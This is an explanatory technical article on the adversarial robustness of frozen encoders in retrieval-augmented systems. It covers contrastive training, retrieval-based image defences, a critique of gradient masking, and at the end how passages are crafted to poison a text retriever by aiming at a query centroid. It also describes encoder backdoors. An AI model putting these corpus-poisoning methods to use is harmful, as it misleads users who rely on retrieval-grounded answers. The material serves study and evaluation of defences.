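# Adversarial robustness of separately trained feature extractors in retrieval-augmented systems

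## What is a separately trained feature extractor, and why does retrieval depend on it?

When a retrieval-augmented AI system receives a question or an image, it searches a stored collection (the corpus) for the most similar items and passes them to a second model, the reader, which writes the answer or chooses the label. To make this search possible, a neural network called an encoder, or feature extractor, turns the input and every stored item into an embedding, a vector of typically several hundred numbers. The system treats items with nearby embeddings as similar. The encoder and the search over stored embeddings together make up the retriever.

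A company or university has usually trained the encoder for general use before anyone builds the system that uses it. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which such an encoder keeps returning the right items when someone tries to make it return the wrong ones. Researchers first posed the problem in 2018 for image classifiers that consult similar stored images, and it now also arises for language models that search documents.

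### One query from start to finish

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) describes a question-answering system called DPR. Before any question arrives, the system splits the English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words. It uses an encoder to convert each passage into a vector of 768 numbers and stores the vectors in an index. When a question arrives, a second encoder converts it into a vector of the same length, and a nearest-neighbour search finds the k passages with the closest vectors (the top-k, with k typically between 20 and 100). The reader then looks for the answer only in those passages.

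Two formulas for closeness are in common use, the dot product and the cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{dot}(q,p)=\sum_i q_i p_i \qquad\qquad \cos(q,p)=\frac{\sum_i q_i p_i}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

Here q and p are the embeddings of the query and of a stored item, and ‖q‖ is the length of q. The cosine divides out the lengths, so it depends only on the angle between the vectors. If every vector has length 1, the dot product and the cosine are equal. Otherwise, a very long stored vector can have the highest dot product even if its direction doesn't quite match the query's, and an attacker can exploit this too.

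A network that read the question and a passage side by side could judge the match more precisely, but it would have to run 21 million times for each question. Karpukhin and colleagues therefore needed a score that splits into a question part and a passage part, so that the passage part could be computed in advance. Many systems add a side-by-side model as a second stage, which re-orders a short list of candidates. *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, a 2025 survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, describes this two-stage pipeline as the usual design. The second stage can only re-order the passages that the encoder's search returns, so if the right passage ranks 5,000th in that search, no later component will receive it.

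### How training decides what counts as close

DPR learned from labelled pairs: a question, and a passage known to answer it. For each question q the training procedure takes the right passage p⁺ and n wrong ones, and minimises

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,p^+)}}{e^{s(q,p^+)}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{s(q,p_j^-)}}$$

where s is the dot product. The fraction approaches 1, and the loss approaches 0, when the right passage outscores all the wrong ones by a wide margin. This is contrastive learning: each step pulls matching pairs together and pushes the others apart. Most of the wrong passages cost nothing extra. In a batch of 128 questions, the right passages of the other 127 serve as wrong answers for the one at hand, and Karpukhin and colleagues added a harder decoy for each question, a passage that shares many of its words but lacks the answer. On Google search questions, the right answer appeared in DPR's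 top five passages 65.2% of the time, against 42.9% for BM25, the standard keyword method.

Labelled pairs are expensive, and outside English large sets of them are rare. Izacard, Caron and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Dense Information Retrieval with Contrastive Learning*, did without them. They cut two random spans out of one document and treated those as the matching pair, with spans from other documents as the wrong answers. The loss has the same form as DPR's, except that a constant called the temperature divides every score. To keep many wrong answers on hand, they held a queue of embeddings from earlier batches. A slow-moving copy of the encoder produced these, with weights that follow the main encoder's as a running average:

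$$\theta_{copy}\leftarrow m\,\theta_{copy}+(1-m)\,\theta_{main}$$

with m between 0 and 1. The resulting encoder, Contriever, trained only on Wikipedia and web text. It beat BM25 on 11 of the 15 datasets in BEIR, a benchmark collection for retrieval, by the share of relevant documents found in the top 100.

The best-known label-free image encoder is probably *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023). Its training is not contrastive, so it uses no mismatched pairs as negative examples. Two networks, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same image, and each produces a probability distribution over a set of learned prototypes. The student is trained to minimise −Σ p_t log p_s, which is smallest when its distribution p_s matches the teacher's distribution p_t. The teacher is a running average of past versions of the student. A second loss trains the student to match the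 teacher's output for image patches hidden from the student, and a third term spreads the embeddings out within each batch. People still shaped the data to some extent, because the researchers selected the 142 million training images from a pool of 1.2 billion partly by their resemblance to curated collections such as ImageNet.

These losses train the encoder to place ordinary text and photographs well, but none of them includes a term for inputs designed to fool the encoder. The encoder can place a string of words that nobody would write anywhere in the space, including right next to thousands of real questions, without increasing the training loss.

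### What "separately trained" means in practice

The encoder is trained before the system around it exists, and its weights usually stay frozen afterwards. Oquab and colleagues released DINOv2's weights and code under an open licence. Its successor, *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), is explicitly meant for reuse, with a single frozen encoder of 7 billion parameters for many different tasks and a family of smaller versions that others can use off the shelf. DPR and Contriever are also public. Many unrelated systems can therefore use the same weights and share any errors in them.

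Joint training is possible, but it tends to be partial. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), whose paper *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* gave RAG its name, trained the query encoder together with the language model that wrote the answers. They kept the document encoder and the index fixed because each update to the document encoder would have made the stored embeddings outdated, and they found that they could get strong results without updating it.

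The separation is visible in the interfaces of current products. According to Google's *File search* documentation, the service splits uploaded files into chunks, embeds them and passes the chunks nearest to a query to a Gemini model. The developer names the embedding model when creating the store and the Gemini model in a later call. OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft sell competing products for companies, according to VentureBeat's *Why Google's File Search could displace DIY RAG stacks in the enterprise*. Customers quoted on Google DeepMind's *Gemini Embedding 2* page include Everlaw, which works with legal case materials, and Sparkonomy, which indexes millions of minutes of video.

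*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis et al., 2026) reports that encoders built from large language models, such as Qwen3-Embedding, now dominate the main search benchmarks in place of those built on the older and smaller BERT. Retrieval has also moved onto phones and industrial controllers, and *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy, Chalapathi et al., 2026) describes systems there that keep the whole index on the device. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang et al., 2026) lists "agentic RAG", which adds stateful interaction with outside resources, among the newer variants of RAG. An agent that saves notes from past sessions as embeddings and searches them later depends on its encoder just as a document search does.

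### What this means for security

An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Attackers often have white-box access to the encoders used in retrieval because, as Tran and colleagues note, they can download open models from public platforms such as Hugging Face. For most AI products, such access is only a worst-case assumption. With the weights, attackers can compute gradients (which show how each small change to an input would move its embedding) and test an attack as often as they like without the target being able to notice. They still have to find out which encoder the target uses. Encoders that a company serves only over the internet fall somewhere in between. Google's *Embeddings* documentation, for example, shows developers how to request the embedding of any text they choose, and an embedding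 reveals much more than a ranked list of results would.

A better reader does not fix the encoder either. The reader typically receives the retrieved items as text or images, and training it does not change which items are retrieved. It can partly compensate for poor retrieval. When no retrieved document contained the right answer, Lewis and colleagues' system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly from what the language model had learned earlier. Today's readers contain far more knowledge than that 2020 model. But those were ordinary search failures in which the retrieved text was only unhelpful, whereas an attacker can write a passage to support a particular false answer.

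Replacing the encoder is the obvious remedy, but it means re-encoding every stored document. Embeddings from different encoders cannot share an index, and according to *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) the same holds for two versions of one model. The paper says that re-encoding 138 million documents takes more than ten hours on eight H200 processors, and treats this as prohibitive. That may be a fair objection to frequent re-encoding, but it seems overstated for doing it once. At the OpenAI prices the paper quotes (2 to 13 US cents per million tokens), and assuming roughly 1.3 tokens per word, re-encoding DPR's 21 million Wikipedia passages would cost about 55 to 360 dollars.

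The changeover itself is the harder part. The standard route, as *Drift-Adapter* (2025) describes it, is to build a complete second index in parallel, validate it and then switch the traffic over. Some shortcuts keep the old index and translate new queries into its vector space, but Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When the Bill Falls* that these rarely helped. They tested five kinds of translator on 15 pairs of old and new encoders, and on 14 of the pairs all five gave worse results than the old encoder. On the remaining pair, a smaller and a larger version of Qwen3-Embedding, at least one translator beat the old encoder, but by too small a margin to count as an improvement. Replacing the old index requires encoding every document again, which takes days of processor time for hundreds of millions of documents. The old encoder keeps handling queries during a standard rebuild, so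 any input that fooled it before still does.

### Adversarial examples and the three points of attack

An adversarial example is an input altered or built so that a model gets it wrong where a person would not. Attacks on images are usually limited to changing each pixel value by at most a fixed perturbation budget, such as 4/255, so that the altered image looks the same as the original. Text can't be changed in such small steps, so attackers swap or insert words instead. A new passage planted in a corpus has no original to stay close to, so no budget needs to apply.

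A two-dimensional example shows where an attacker can intervene. Suppose the query's embedding is (0.8, 0.6) and the corpus holds item A at (1, 0) and item B at (0, 1). All three vectors have length 1, so their dot products and cosine similarities are equal. A scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8, and B scores 0.6. With k = 1, the reader receives A.

The first point of attack is the query. Suppose a small change to the input pushes its embedding to (0.6, 0.8). A then scores 0.6 and B scores 0.8, so the reader receives B. The embedding has turned by about 16 degrees, but any turn over about 8 degrees would have been enough, because the order flips at the diagonal. In general, the shortest push that gives two items equal scores is the difference between their scores divided by the distance between them, here 0.2/1.41, or about 0.14. The attacker cannot set the embedding directly and must find a change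 to the input that moves it that far. This kind of attack suits someone who supplies the input and wants a wrong result, such as a person uploading a doctored picture to a classifier. People who type a question into a search box mostly want the right answer, so Li and colleagues test the query side with misspellings and paraphrases of the kind users produce by accident.

An attacker can also leave the query unchanged and add an item C to the corpus at (0.8, 0.6). It scores 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.0 and ranks above both A and B. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) call this corpus poisoning in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*. They distinguish it from poisoning the training data because it leaves the encoder unchanged. The attacker only needs a way to add text to the collection, which nearly anyone has when the corpus draws on Wikipedia or Reddit.

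The remaining point of attack is the encoder's training. Someone who can influence it could make the encoder map every query containing a chosen trigger word to (0, 1), so that B scores 1.0, while encoding all other queries normally. Everyone who downloads the weights also gets this backdoor.

For corpus poisoning the standard measure is the attack success rate at k. Zhong and colleagues define it as the share of test queries for which at least one crafted item appears in the top-k:

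$$\mathrm{ASR@}k=\frac{\text{number of test queries with a crafted item in the top-}k}{\text{number of test queries}}$$

If a planted passage reaches the top 20 for 30 queries out of 100, the rate at 20 is 30%. For a given set of crafted items, the rate cannot fall as k grows, so rates at different k are not comparable. The rate also measures only whether planted passages are retrieved, not whether they affect the reader's answer. Liu and colleagues instead define robustness by how little an ordinary quality score, such as the share of relevant documents found, drops under attack. The two measures can disagree badly. For example, a crafted passage in twentieth place, below nineteen good ones, is a complete success by the first measure but barely changes the second.

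## Does retrieval protect an image classifier from adversarial inputs?

Retrieval was first used in this field as a defence. Zhao, Li and Cho's *Retrieval as a defense mechanism against adversarial examples in convolutional neural networks* (February 2018) proposed an image classifier that looks up similar images in a stored collection and classifies a mixture of those instead of the user's image. Several groups tried versions of this idea over the next seven years, and most reported large gains in robustness. Much of the gain disappeared when someone properly attacked the search for similar images. The most impressive recent result, from 2025, is probably due in large part to testing with an attack that could not work as intended.

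### The standard attacks

Most of the experiments use the same few attacks, which start from a correctly classified image x with label y. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the classifier's loss L with respect to the pixels. For each pixel, the gradient tells the attacker whether a higher or a lower value would make the error worse. The attacker then moves every pixel by the same amount ε in the harmful direction:

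$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

Iterative FGSM takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) also starts at a random point near the image and pulls the result back inside the perturbation budget after each step. The Square attack needs no gradient; it changes randomly placed square patches, queries the classifier and keeps the changes that help. PGD is normally much stronger than Square because it uses the gradient to choose each step, while Square has to find useful changes by trial and error.

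### A classifier that receives only the neighbours

Zhao and Cho (2018), in *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, worked the idea out in full. Their system has a fixed encoder φ′, which they had trained beforehand as part of an ordinary classifier. This encoder finds the K stored images nearest to the input, with K set to 5 or 10. A second network φ turns the input x and each retrieved image x′ₖ into feature vectors. The system then scores each neighbour against the input, converts the scores into weights and mixes the neighbours accordingly:

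$$\beta_k=\phi(x'_k)^\top U\,\phi(x)\qquad a_k=\frac{e^{\beta_k}}{\sum_j e^{\beta_j}}\qquad P(x)=\sum_k a_k\,\phi(x'_k)$$

U is a matrix learned in training, and the final classifier g receives only P(x). Because the weights are positive and add up to 1, P(x) lies in the convex hull of the neighbours' feature vectors. For two neighbours the hull is the line segment between their vectors, and for three it is a triangle.

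If two neighbours have feature vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the input is at (0.8, 0.6), and U changes nothing, then the scores are 0.8 and 0.6, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45, and the classifier receives (0.55, 0.45). An attacker who leaves the neighbours unchanged can move this point only along the segment between them. Zhao and Cho thought that many adversarial images lie outside the region that real photographs occupy, where a classifier behaves more or less arbitrarily because it had no training examples there. Replacing such an image with a mixture of real ones brings the input back into the region where the classifier was trained.

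The classifier also has to give sensible outputs for points between the neighbours, where training examples are scarce too. Zhao and Cho addressed this with local mixup. They mixed the neighbours' feature vectors using random weights and trained the classifier to output the same mixture of the neighbours' labels, so a mixture of 70% cat and 30% dog should be classified as 70% cat and 30% dog. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, local mixup with five neighbours raised accuracy from 72.57% to 75.60% on ordinary images and from 42.97% to 46.37% under a moderate FGSM attack. With ten neighbours, it made almost no difference under that attack.

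None of this helps if φ′ returns the wrong neighbours. Zhao, Li and Cho had already noted that the feature vector from another classifier "may be a source of attack on its own", and they planned to test an unsupervised extractor instead.

### Attacking the classifier and attacking the search

In the direct attack, one of two scenarios Zhao and Cho tested, the attacker knows the whole system except the stored images and the search engine. Their plots show that the retrieval classifier beat the plain network on all three datasets. The earlier abstract by Zhao, Li and Cho gives figures for a similar situation on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with 100,000 stored images hidden from the attacker. Iterative FGSM with ε at 0.02 reduced the plain network's accuracy from 95.27% to 37.13%, and that of the retrieval classifier with ten neighbours from 91.91% to 64.97%. With ε at 0.08, their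 accuracies were 0.35% and 18.40%.

In the retrieval attack, the attacker also gets φ′ and its original classifier head, g′. The table gives results for ten neighbours with local mixup. Zhao and Cho measured attack strength as the average squared change per pixel divided by the squared range of pixel values, so a strength of 0.0001 means a typical change of 1% of the range, or about 2.5/255.

| Dataset | Attack | Strength | Plain network | With retrieval |
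|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0 | 85.15% | 80.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.0001 | 14.05% | 53% |
| CIFAR-10 | Iterative FGSM | 0.00008 | 2.59% | 54.36% |
| ImageNet | None | 0 | 88.98% | 77.68% |
| ImageNet | FGSM | 0.0001 | 15% | 20.17% |
| ImageNet | Iterative FGSM | 0.00004 | 1.82% | 17.67% |

On CIFAR-10, retrieval lowers ordinary accuracy by about four points but preserves much more accuracy under attack. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it lowers ordinary accuracy by eleven points, and the FGSM attack removes nearly all the benefit. The ImageNet figures count an answer as correct if the right class is among the top five guesses. The paper's text gives 0.20 where its table has 20.17. One likely reason for the difference between the datasets is that on ImageNet Zhao and Cho used the same frozen network for φ and φ′ and started the new classifier from the old head, so an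 image that fooled the old head was already likely to fool the new system.

Even the CIFAR-10 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attack on the retrieval system was not optimised to change the retrieved neighbours. It maximised the error of g′(φ′(x)), the old head on top of the encoder, and the deployed system does not use that head. The results for DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that flips a classifier's decision, fit this reading. On ImageNet, DeepFool left the retrieval classifier at 35.74%, 35.72% and 35.71% as the allowed change grew fourfold, probably because it flipped the old head's decision early on and then stopped.

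In one example from Zhao and Cho, most of the retrieved images still contained fish after an attack on a photograph of a fish. They concluded that the robustness was largely due to the retrieval engine, but the attack was not designed to make the engine return anything other than fish. A proper test would move φ′(x) towards the stored images of another class. This is no harder to set up, since φ′ is an ordinary neural network and the attacker has its weights.

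The design also did worse in an outside test than its CIFAR-10 results suggest. In *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) measured 25.9% top-1 accuracy for Zhao and Cho's network under PGD on ImageNet, compared with 3.8% for an undefended network of a larger type.

### Neighbours at every layer

Another 2018 proposal kept the ordinary network but searched for neighbours at each of its layers. In Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which Papernot and McDaniel describe in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (2018), the input runs through a trained network, and at each layer the system finds the 75 training images with the most similar internal representations. It then counts, for each possible label j, how many of these neighbours carry a different label:

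$$n(x,j)=\sum_{\text{layers}}\#\{\text{neighbours of }x\text{ whose label is not }j\}$$

A low count means that the training data support label j. The system compares the count with those of held-out images whose labels it knows. The label's score is the share of held-out images with a count at least as high. The system predicts the label with the highest score and reports that score as the prediction's credibility. The idea was that an adversarial image might look like the wrong class in the last layer, but its neighbours in the early layers would still belong to the right one.

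This worked fairly well against attacks on the underlying network. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, iterative FGSM reduced accuracy to 0.7% for the plain network and 16.8% for the neighbour version. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, the neighbour version recovered 94.4%. Images that have only just crossed the decision boundary presumably still have neighbours mostly from the correct class.

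Papernot and McDaniel also built an adaptive attack, which altered an input until its first-layer representation resembled that of a "guide" image from another class. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST inputs, with changes of up to 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and on 70.0% of SVHN inputs, with changes of up to 0.1. They argued that many of the successful images had become ambiguous to people as well.

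Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, pointed out that the guide attack demands too much. An attacker does not need to match any particular image, only to win most of the votes. The obstacle is that a vote is all or nothing. A training image counts if its distance to the input is at most η, the distance of the k-th neighbour, and otherwise it doesn't count at all. Moving the input slightly usually changes no votes, so the gradient is zero and gives the attacker no direction. Sitawarin and Wagner replaced the hard cutoff with a sigmoid σ, a smooth curve from 0 to 1, and minimised

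$$\sum_i w_i\,\sigma\big(\lVert x_i-(x+\delta)\rVert-\eta\big)$$

over the perturbation δ, adding up the same expression for every layer's representations. The weight wᵢ is 1 for training images of the wrong class the attacker wants and −1 for others, so minimising the sum draws the input within range of wrong-class images. The defence still uses the hard vote, and the attacker uses the smooth version only to find a direction.

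Deep k-Nearest Neighbors kept 88.91% accuracy on MNIST when the guide attack changed each pixel by up to 0.2. The smoothed attack reduced the same defence's accuracy to 17.44% at that limit, and to zero when pixels could change by up to 0.3.

Credibility scores were less useful for detecting adversarial images than hoped. Rejecting every input with a credibility below 0.1 would still let through 28% of the adversarial images made with a budget of 0.2 and 43% of those made with 0.3, and it would cut accuracy on ordinary digits from 98.83% to 91.15%. Sitawarin and Wagner still considered credibility a better detector than an ordinary network's confidence.

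### A larger collection of neighbours

Dubey and colleagues tested whether larger databases would help, using up to 50 billion public images from a social media site. For each input, their system finds the 50 nearest stored images and averages their precomputed class probabilities, giving more weight to images for which the classifier's prediction is more confident. As in the 2018 design, the system never applies the classifier to the input itself.

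Their best results came from a smaller database of one billion images, selected for hashtags matching ImageNet's classes. When the attacker used PGD to build images on the same network without knowing about the defence, accuracy was 3.8% without the defence and 46.2% with it. When the images were built on a different network, accuracy was 4.6% without the defence and 58.7% with it. With only the 1.3 million ImageNet training images as the database, the defended network's accuracy was 28.6% under the first attack and 31.2% under the second. Accuracy rose by a roughly constant number of points with each doubling of the database.

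Dubey and colleagues then attacked their own system. One of their attacks targets the encoder directly, using the gradient of the distance between the input's embedding and those of its neighbours. The defence gave only limited protection when the attacker had the same billion images. It worked better when the attacker's collection was smaller or overlapped little with the defender's, but accuracy fell quickly as the overlap grew. The protection therefore depends on keeping the database secret. Dubey and colleagues accept that this is insecure against a fully informed attacker but think it may be practical, because few attackers could assemble the same hundreds of millions of images. Their argument is reasonable for a private photo collection, but much less so for a system that searches a public one.

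Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, returned with a stronger attack. The 2019 version had chosen its target images and the cutoff η once, at the start, although both become outdated as the input moves. The new version recomputes them regularly and also starts some attempts from nearby images of a wrong class, in case the search gets stuck. It fooled all 100 test digits on every model they tried. They compared the models by the average size of the change needed, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes:

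| Model (MNIST) | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 1.40 | 2.83 |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | 1.75 | 2.46 |
| Neighbours at one late layer only | 1.52 | 2.30 |
| Small version of Dubey and colleagues' defence | 1.26 | 2.40 |

Of these models, the one-layer version is closest to a modern retrieval system, which searches a single set of embeddings. Its neighbour search made it little more robust than an ordinary network. Networks trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, were more robust without neighbour search than with it. The comparison is not quite even, because Sitawarin and Wagner used a different attack, Carlini-Wagner, on the networks alone. They also warned that a test on digits could not show how well the web-scale defence would work on ImageNet. A paper from another group, *AdvKnn* (2019), presents the same kind of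 attack but gets approximate gradients from a small differentiable network that imitates the neighbour search. By 2020, a vote among neighbours was no longer a serious obstacle to an attacker with the encoder's weights.

### Retrieval with a modern frozen encoder

Braakman (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmentation for Adversarial Robust Visual Classification*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, revived the idea with a much better encoder. The system uses DINOv2, the label-free image encoder, with frozen weights. A memory holds the embeddings kᵢ of up to 50,000 clean training images, spread evenly over the classes. For an input with embedding e, the system computes the cosine similarity sᵢ to every stored embedding and turns the similarities into weights:

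$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}\qquad \hat e=\sum_i w_i k_i$$

The constant τ is the temperature. A high temperature spreads the weight over many stored images, and a very low one gives nearly all of it to the nearest. Braakman chose this smooth formula over a hard top-k selection so that gradients could pass through the retrieval step and white-box attacks would be a fair test. The system then blends the input's own embedding with the retrieved mixture,

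$$g=(1-\alpha)\,e+\alpha\,\hat e$$

and passes the result to a small classifier, the only part that needs training. With α = 0 there is no retrieval. With α = 1 the classifier receives nothing but stored images, as in the 2018 design.

Here is what happened under PGD and the Square attack when each could change every pixel by up to 16/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes:

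| α | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, Square | CIFAR-100, no attack | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.1% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 80.7% | 0.0% | 7.2% | 83.5% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| 0.95 | 78.9% | 0.0% | 28.4% | 80.3% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| 0.99 | 78.7% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 80.0% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| 1 | 79.0% | 64.7% | 59.2% | 80.1% | 74.7% | 38.0% |

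On ImageNet, accuracy under PGD was 0.0% at every value of α below 1 that Braakman tried, and 64.7% at 1. Full retrieval lowered ordinary accuracy by about three points. The memory could also be small, since robustness on ImageNet stopped improving at about 2,000 stored images, or two per class.

The jump in these numbers between 0.99 and 1 is suspicious, because a classifier that receives 99% retrieved material should behave much like one that receives 100%. If the numbers reflected real robustness, this would be a remarkable defence, since it requires only a public encoder and a few thousand stored embeddings, with no adversarial training.

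Braakman's explanation is that the attack still reaches the input's own embedding when α scales it down. It can do so because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so a gradient a hundred times smaller gives the same step. But changing this embedding can hardly explain the damage by itself. If e and ê both have a length of about 1, as the thesis's description implies, then completely replacing e at α = 0.99 can turn the blended vector by little more than one degree. Braakman compared the blended vectors for clean and attacked images and found a strong similarity only at α = 1. So at 0.99 the retrieved mixture itself must have changed, which means the attack had found images that retrieve the wrong neighbours.

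The search works the same way at both settings, so the images that made the model fail at 0.99 should retrieve the same wrong neighbours at 1. Testing those images on the full-retrieval model would be easy and informative, but Braakman does not report doing so.

### Gradient masking

The most likely explanation for the jump is gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines a defence as causing gradient masking if it lacks useful gradients for generating adversarial examples. The errors are still there, but an attack that follows the gradient can't find them. Gradients may be missing or wrong because an operation is non-differentiable or numerically unstable, random because the defence is random, or vanishing or exploding because the computation is very deep. Seven of the nine leading defences examined in the 2018 paper depended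 on such effects, according to *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021).

The retrieval defences of 2018 relied on gradient masking, partly on purpose. Zhao, Li and Cho conjectured that a non-differentiable search engine would make the gradient less useful to an attacker, and Zhao and Cho believed that it contributed to their model's robustness against white-box attacks. Masking alone would not explain why they found the model most robust against the Boundary attack, which uses no gradients, but that attack is only one of many gradient-free methods.

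Braakman meant to avoid the problem by making the search differentiable, but a very low temperature brings it back. Suppose two stored images have similarities of 0.80 and 0.79 to the input. The first image's weight changes with its similarity at a rate of w₁w₂/τ. At a temperature of 0.1, the weights are 0.52 and 0.48, and the rate is about 2.5. At 0.001, the second weight is 0.000045 and the rate is 0.045. At 0.00001, the second weight is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer rounds to zero, so the gradient is exactly zero. PGD uses the sign of the gradient to choose its step, so it leaves the input unchanged. At that temperature, the attacker gets no more information from the differentiable formula than from a hard nearest-neighbour search.

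Braakman's temperature experiment fits this closely. It tested temperatures from roughly 0.000001 to 0.001 on CIFAR-100 with α = 1. The model kept its accuracy under PGD at the low end, but accuracy under attack fell to zero as the temperature rose. Braakman suggests that a low temperature makes the model more robust because the model then relies only on the closest stored image, so a small perturbation can't alter the weights. That holds for most small perturbations, but one that makes a different image the closest will shift the weight entirely to that image, and a low temperature doesn't increase the size of the perturbation needed to do this. Building attack images at a high temperature and testing them at a low one could separate the two explanations.

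A more direct check is to compare gradient-based attacks with gradient-free ones. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists better performance by gradient-based attacks as one sign of healthy gradients. An attacker with the weights can do everything a random search can do and more, so if the random search does much better, the gradients are misleading. The comparison requires that both attacks be allowed to change the image by the same amount, and according to the thesis's appendix, PGD and Square had the same per-pixel limits on each dataset.

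PGD is normally a stronger attack than Square, and this holds without retrieval, where accuracy on CIFAR-100 falls to 0.0% under PGD and 0.4% under Square. With full retrieval the order reverses, and accuracy is 74.7% under PGD but 38.0% under Square. Braakman ran PGD on 1,000 images and Square on only 250, but the sampling error on the Square figure is about three percentage points, far too small to explain a 37-point gap. The order also reverses on a dataset of German traffic signs, with 61.1% accuracy under PGD and 28.0% under Square. On ImageNet the figures are 64.7% and 59.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

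Other results support the same conclusion. As the budget grew from 1/255 to 16/255, the full-retrieval model stayed robust under PGD while adversarially trained models lost accuracy. A larger budget gives the attacker strictly more options, so a working attack should become at least somewhat more effective, though Braakman counts the model's stability as an advantage. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no fixed limit on the size of the change, left the model with 79.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100, nearly the same as without any attack (80.1%). Without retrieval, the same attack reduced accuracy to 6.4%. The ImageNet result is less informative because the attack left even the undefended model at 64.0% and was evidently too weak.

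The thesis's appendix also describes a variant that makes a hard selection of 64 neighbours and weights them with a trainable module. Braakman tested it on photographs of indoor rooms with another encoder. Accuracy with full retrieval fell from 72.3% to 25.3% after ten PGD steps and 18.9% after thirty. The numbers aren't directly comparable because the system is different, but a classifier that uses only retrieved images clearly can lose most of its accuracy under PGD.

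Failing one of these checks is evidence of gradient masking, but passing them all doesn't rule it out. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample to the common practice of declaring a defence free of masking if it shows none of five such signs. The retrieval model clearly fails at least one of the checks, so its PGD figures greatly overstate its robustness.

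Full retrieval still helped against the Square attack, raising accuracy from 0.4% to 38.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 3.6% to 59.2% on ImageNet. An attacker who can only query the classifier would probably find the retrieval version harder to fool. These figures are upper limits on robust accuracy, however. A random search like Square also struggles when nearly every small change leaves the output the same, because a near miss then looks identical to a complete failure.

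An attacker with the encoder's weights has a better option that ignores both the softmax weights and the classifier. The attacker can pick a stored image of another class and use DINOv2's gradient to move the input's embedding towards it until that image becomes the nearest neighbour. This approach had already worked against Deep k-Nearest Neighbors in 2019. Braakman did not try it and, in the thesis's conclusion, recommends attacks on the retrieval module as future work.

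## How is a passage crafted to fool a text encoder whose weights are known?

To plant a passage, an attacker chooses a point in the embedding space from which the retriever will return it, then searches for text that the encoder maps there. The attacker can calculate the point with simple algebra. The search covers an enormous number of possible texts, and researchers have become much better at it since 2023. In the attacks described here, the attacker has the encoder's weights and can add passages to the corpus but cannot change existing ones.

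### Where to aim

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, assume that the attacker has a sample Q of the queries users are likely to ask. For each query q, let t_q be the score of the passage now in k-th place. A planted passage p reaches the top-k if it scores higher than t_q, so its attack success rate at k on this sample is

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}\big[E(q)\cdot E(p)>t_q\big]$$

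E is the encoder, and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and as 0 otherwise. The attacker can't maximise this directly. The thresholds depend on a corpus that the attacker may not be able to read, and the bracket jumps from 0 to 1, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore drop the thresholds and maximise the average score instead. Because the dot product is linear, the average moves inside:

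$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E(q)\cdot E(p)=\Big(\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}E(q)\Big)\cdot E(p)=\bar q\cdot E(p)$$

The attack now depends on the queries only through their mean q̄, also called the centroid. Once the attacker has computed q̄, attacking a group of 25,000 queries takes no more computation than attacking a single one. The same holds for encoders that use cosine similarity, once every embedding is scaled to length 1.

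A single passage can target a group of similar queries much more easily than a mixed group. Suppose two queries have the embeddings (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Their mean is (0.7, 0.7), and the passage embedding of length 1 in the same direction, (0.71, 0.71), scores 0.99 with both. If the query embeddings are instead (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best passage embedding is the same but scores only 0.71 with each.

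A passage that maximises the average score can still miss the top-k. In the second example, if ordinary passages score 0.8 for each query, the planted one ranks first for neither. Ben-Tov and Sharif write that fully maximising the average guarantees a place in the top-k, but that can be true only if the attacker can make the embedding vector as long as necessary, and cosine similarity ignores length. Still, in their experiments on queries about a single topic, the average score and the success rate rose together.

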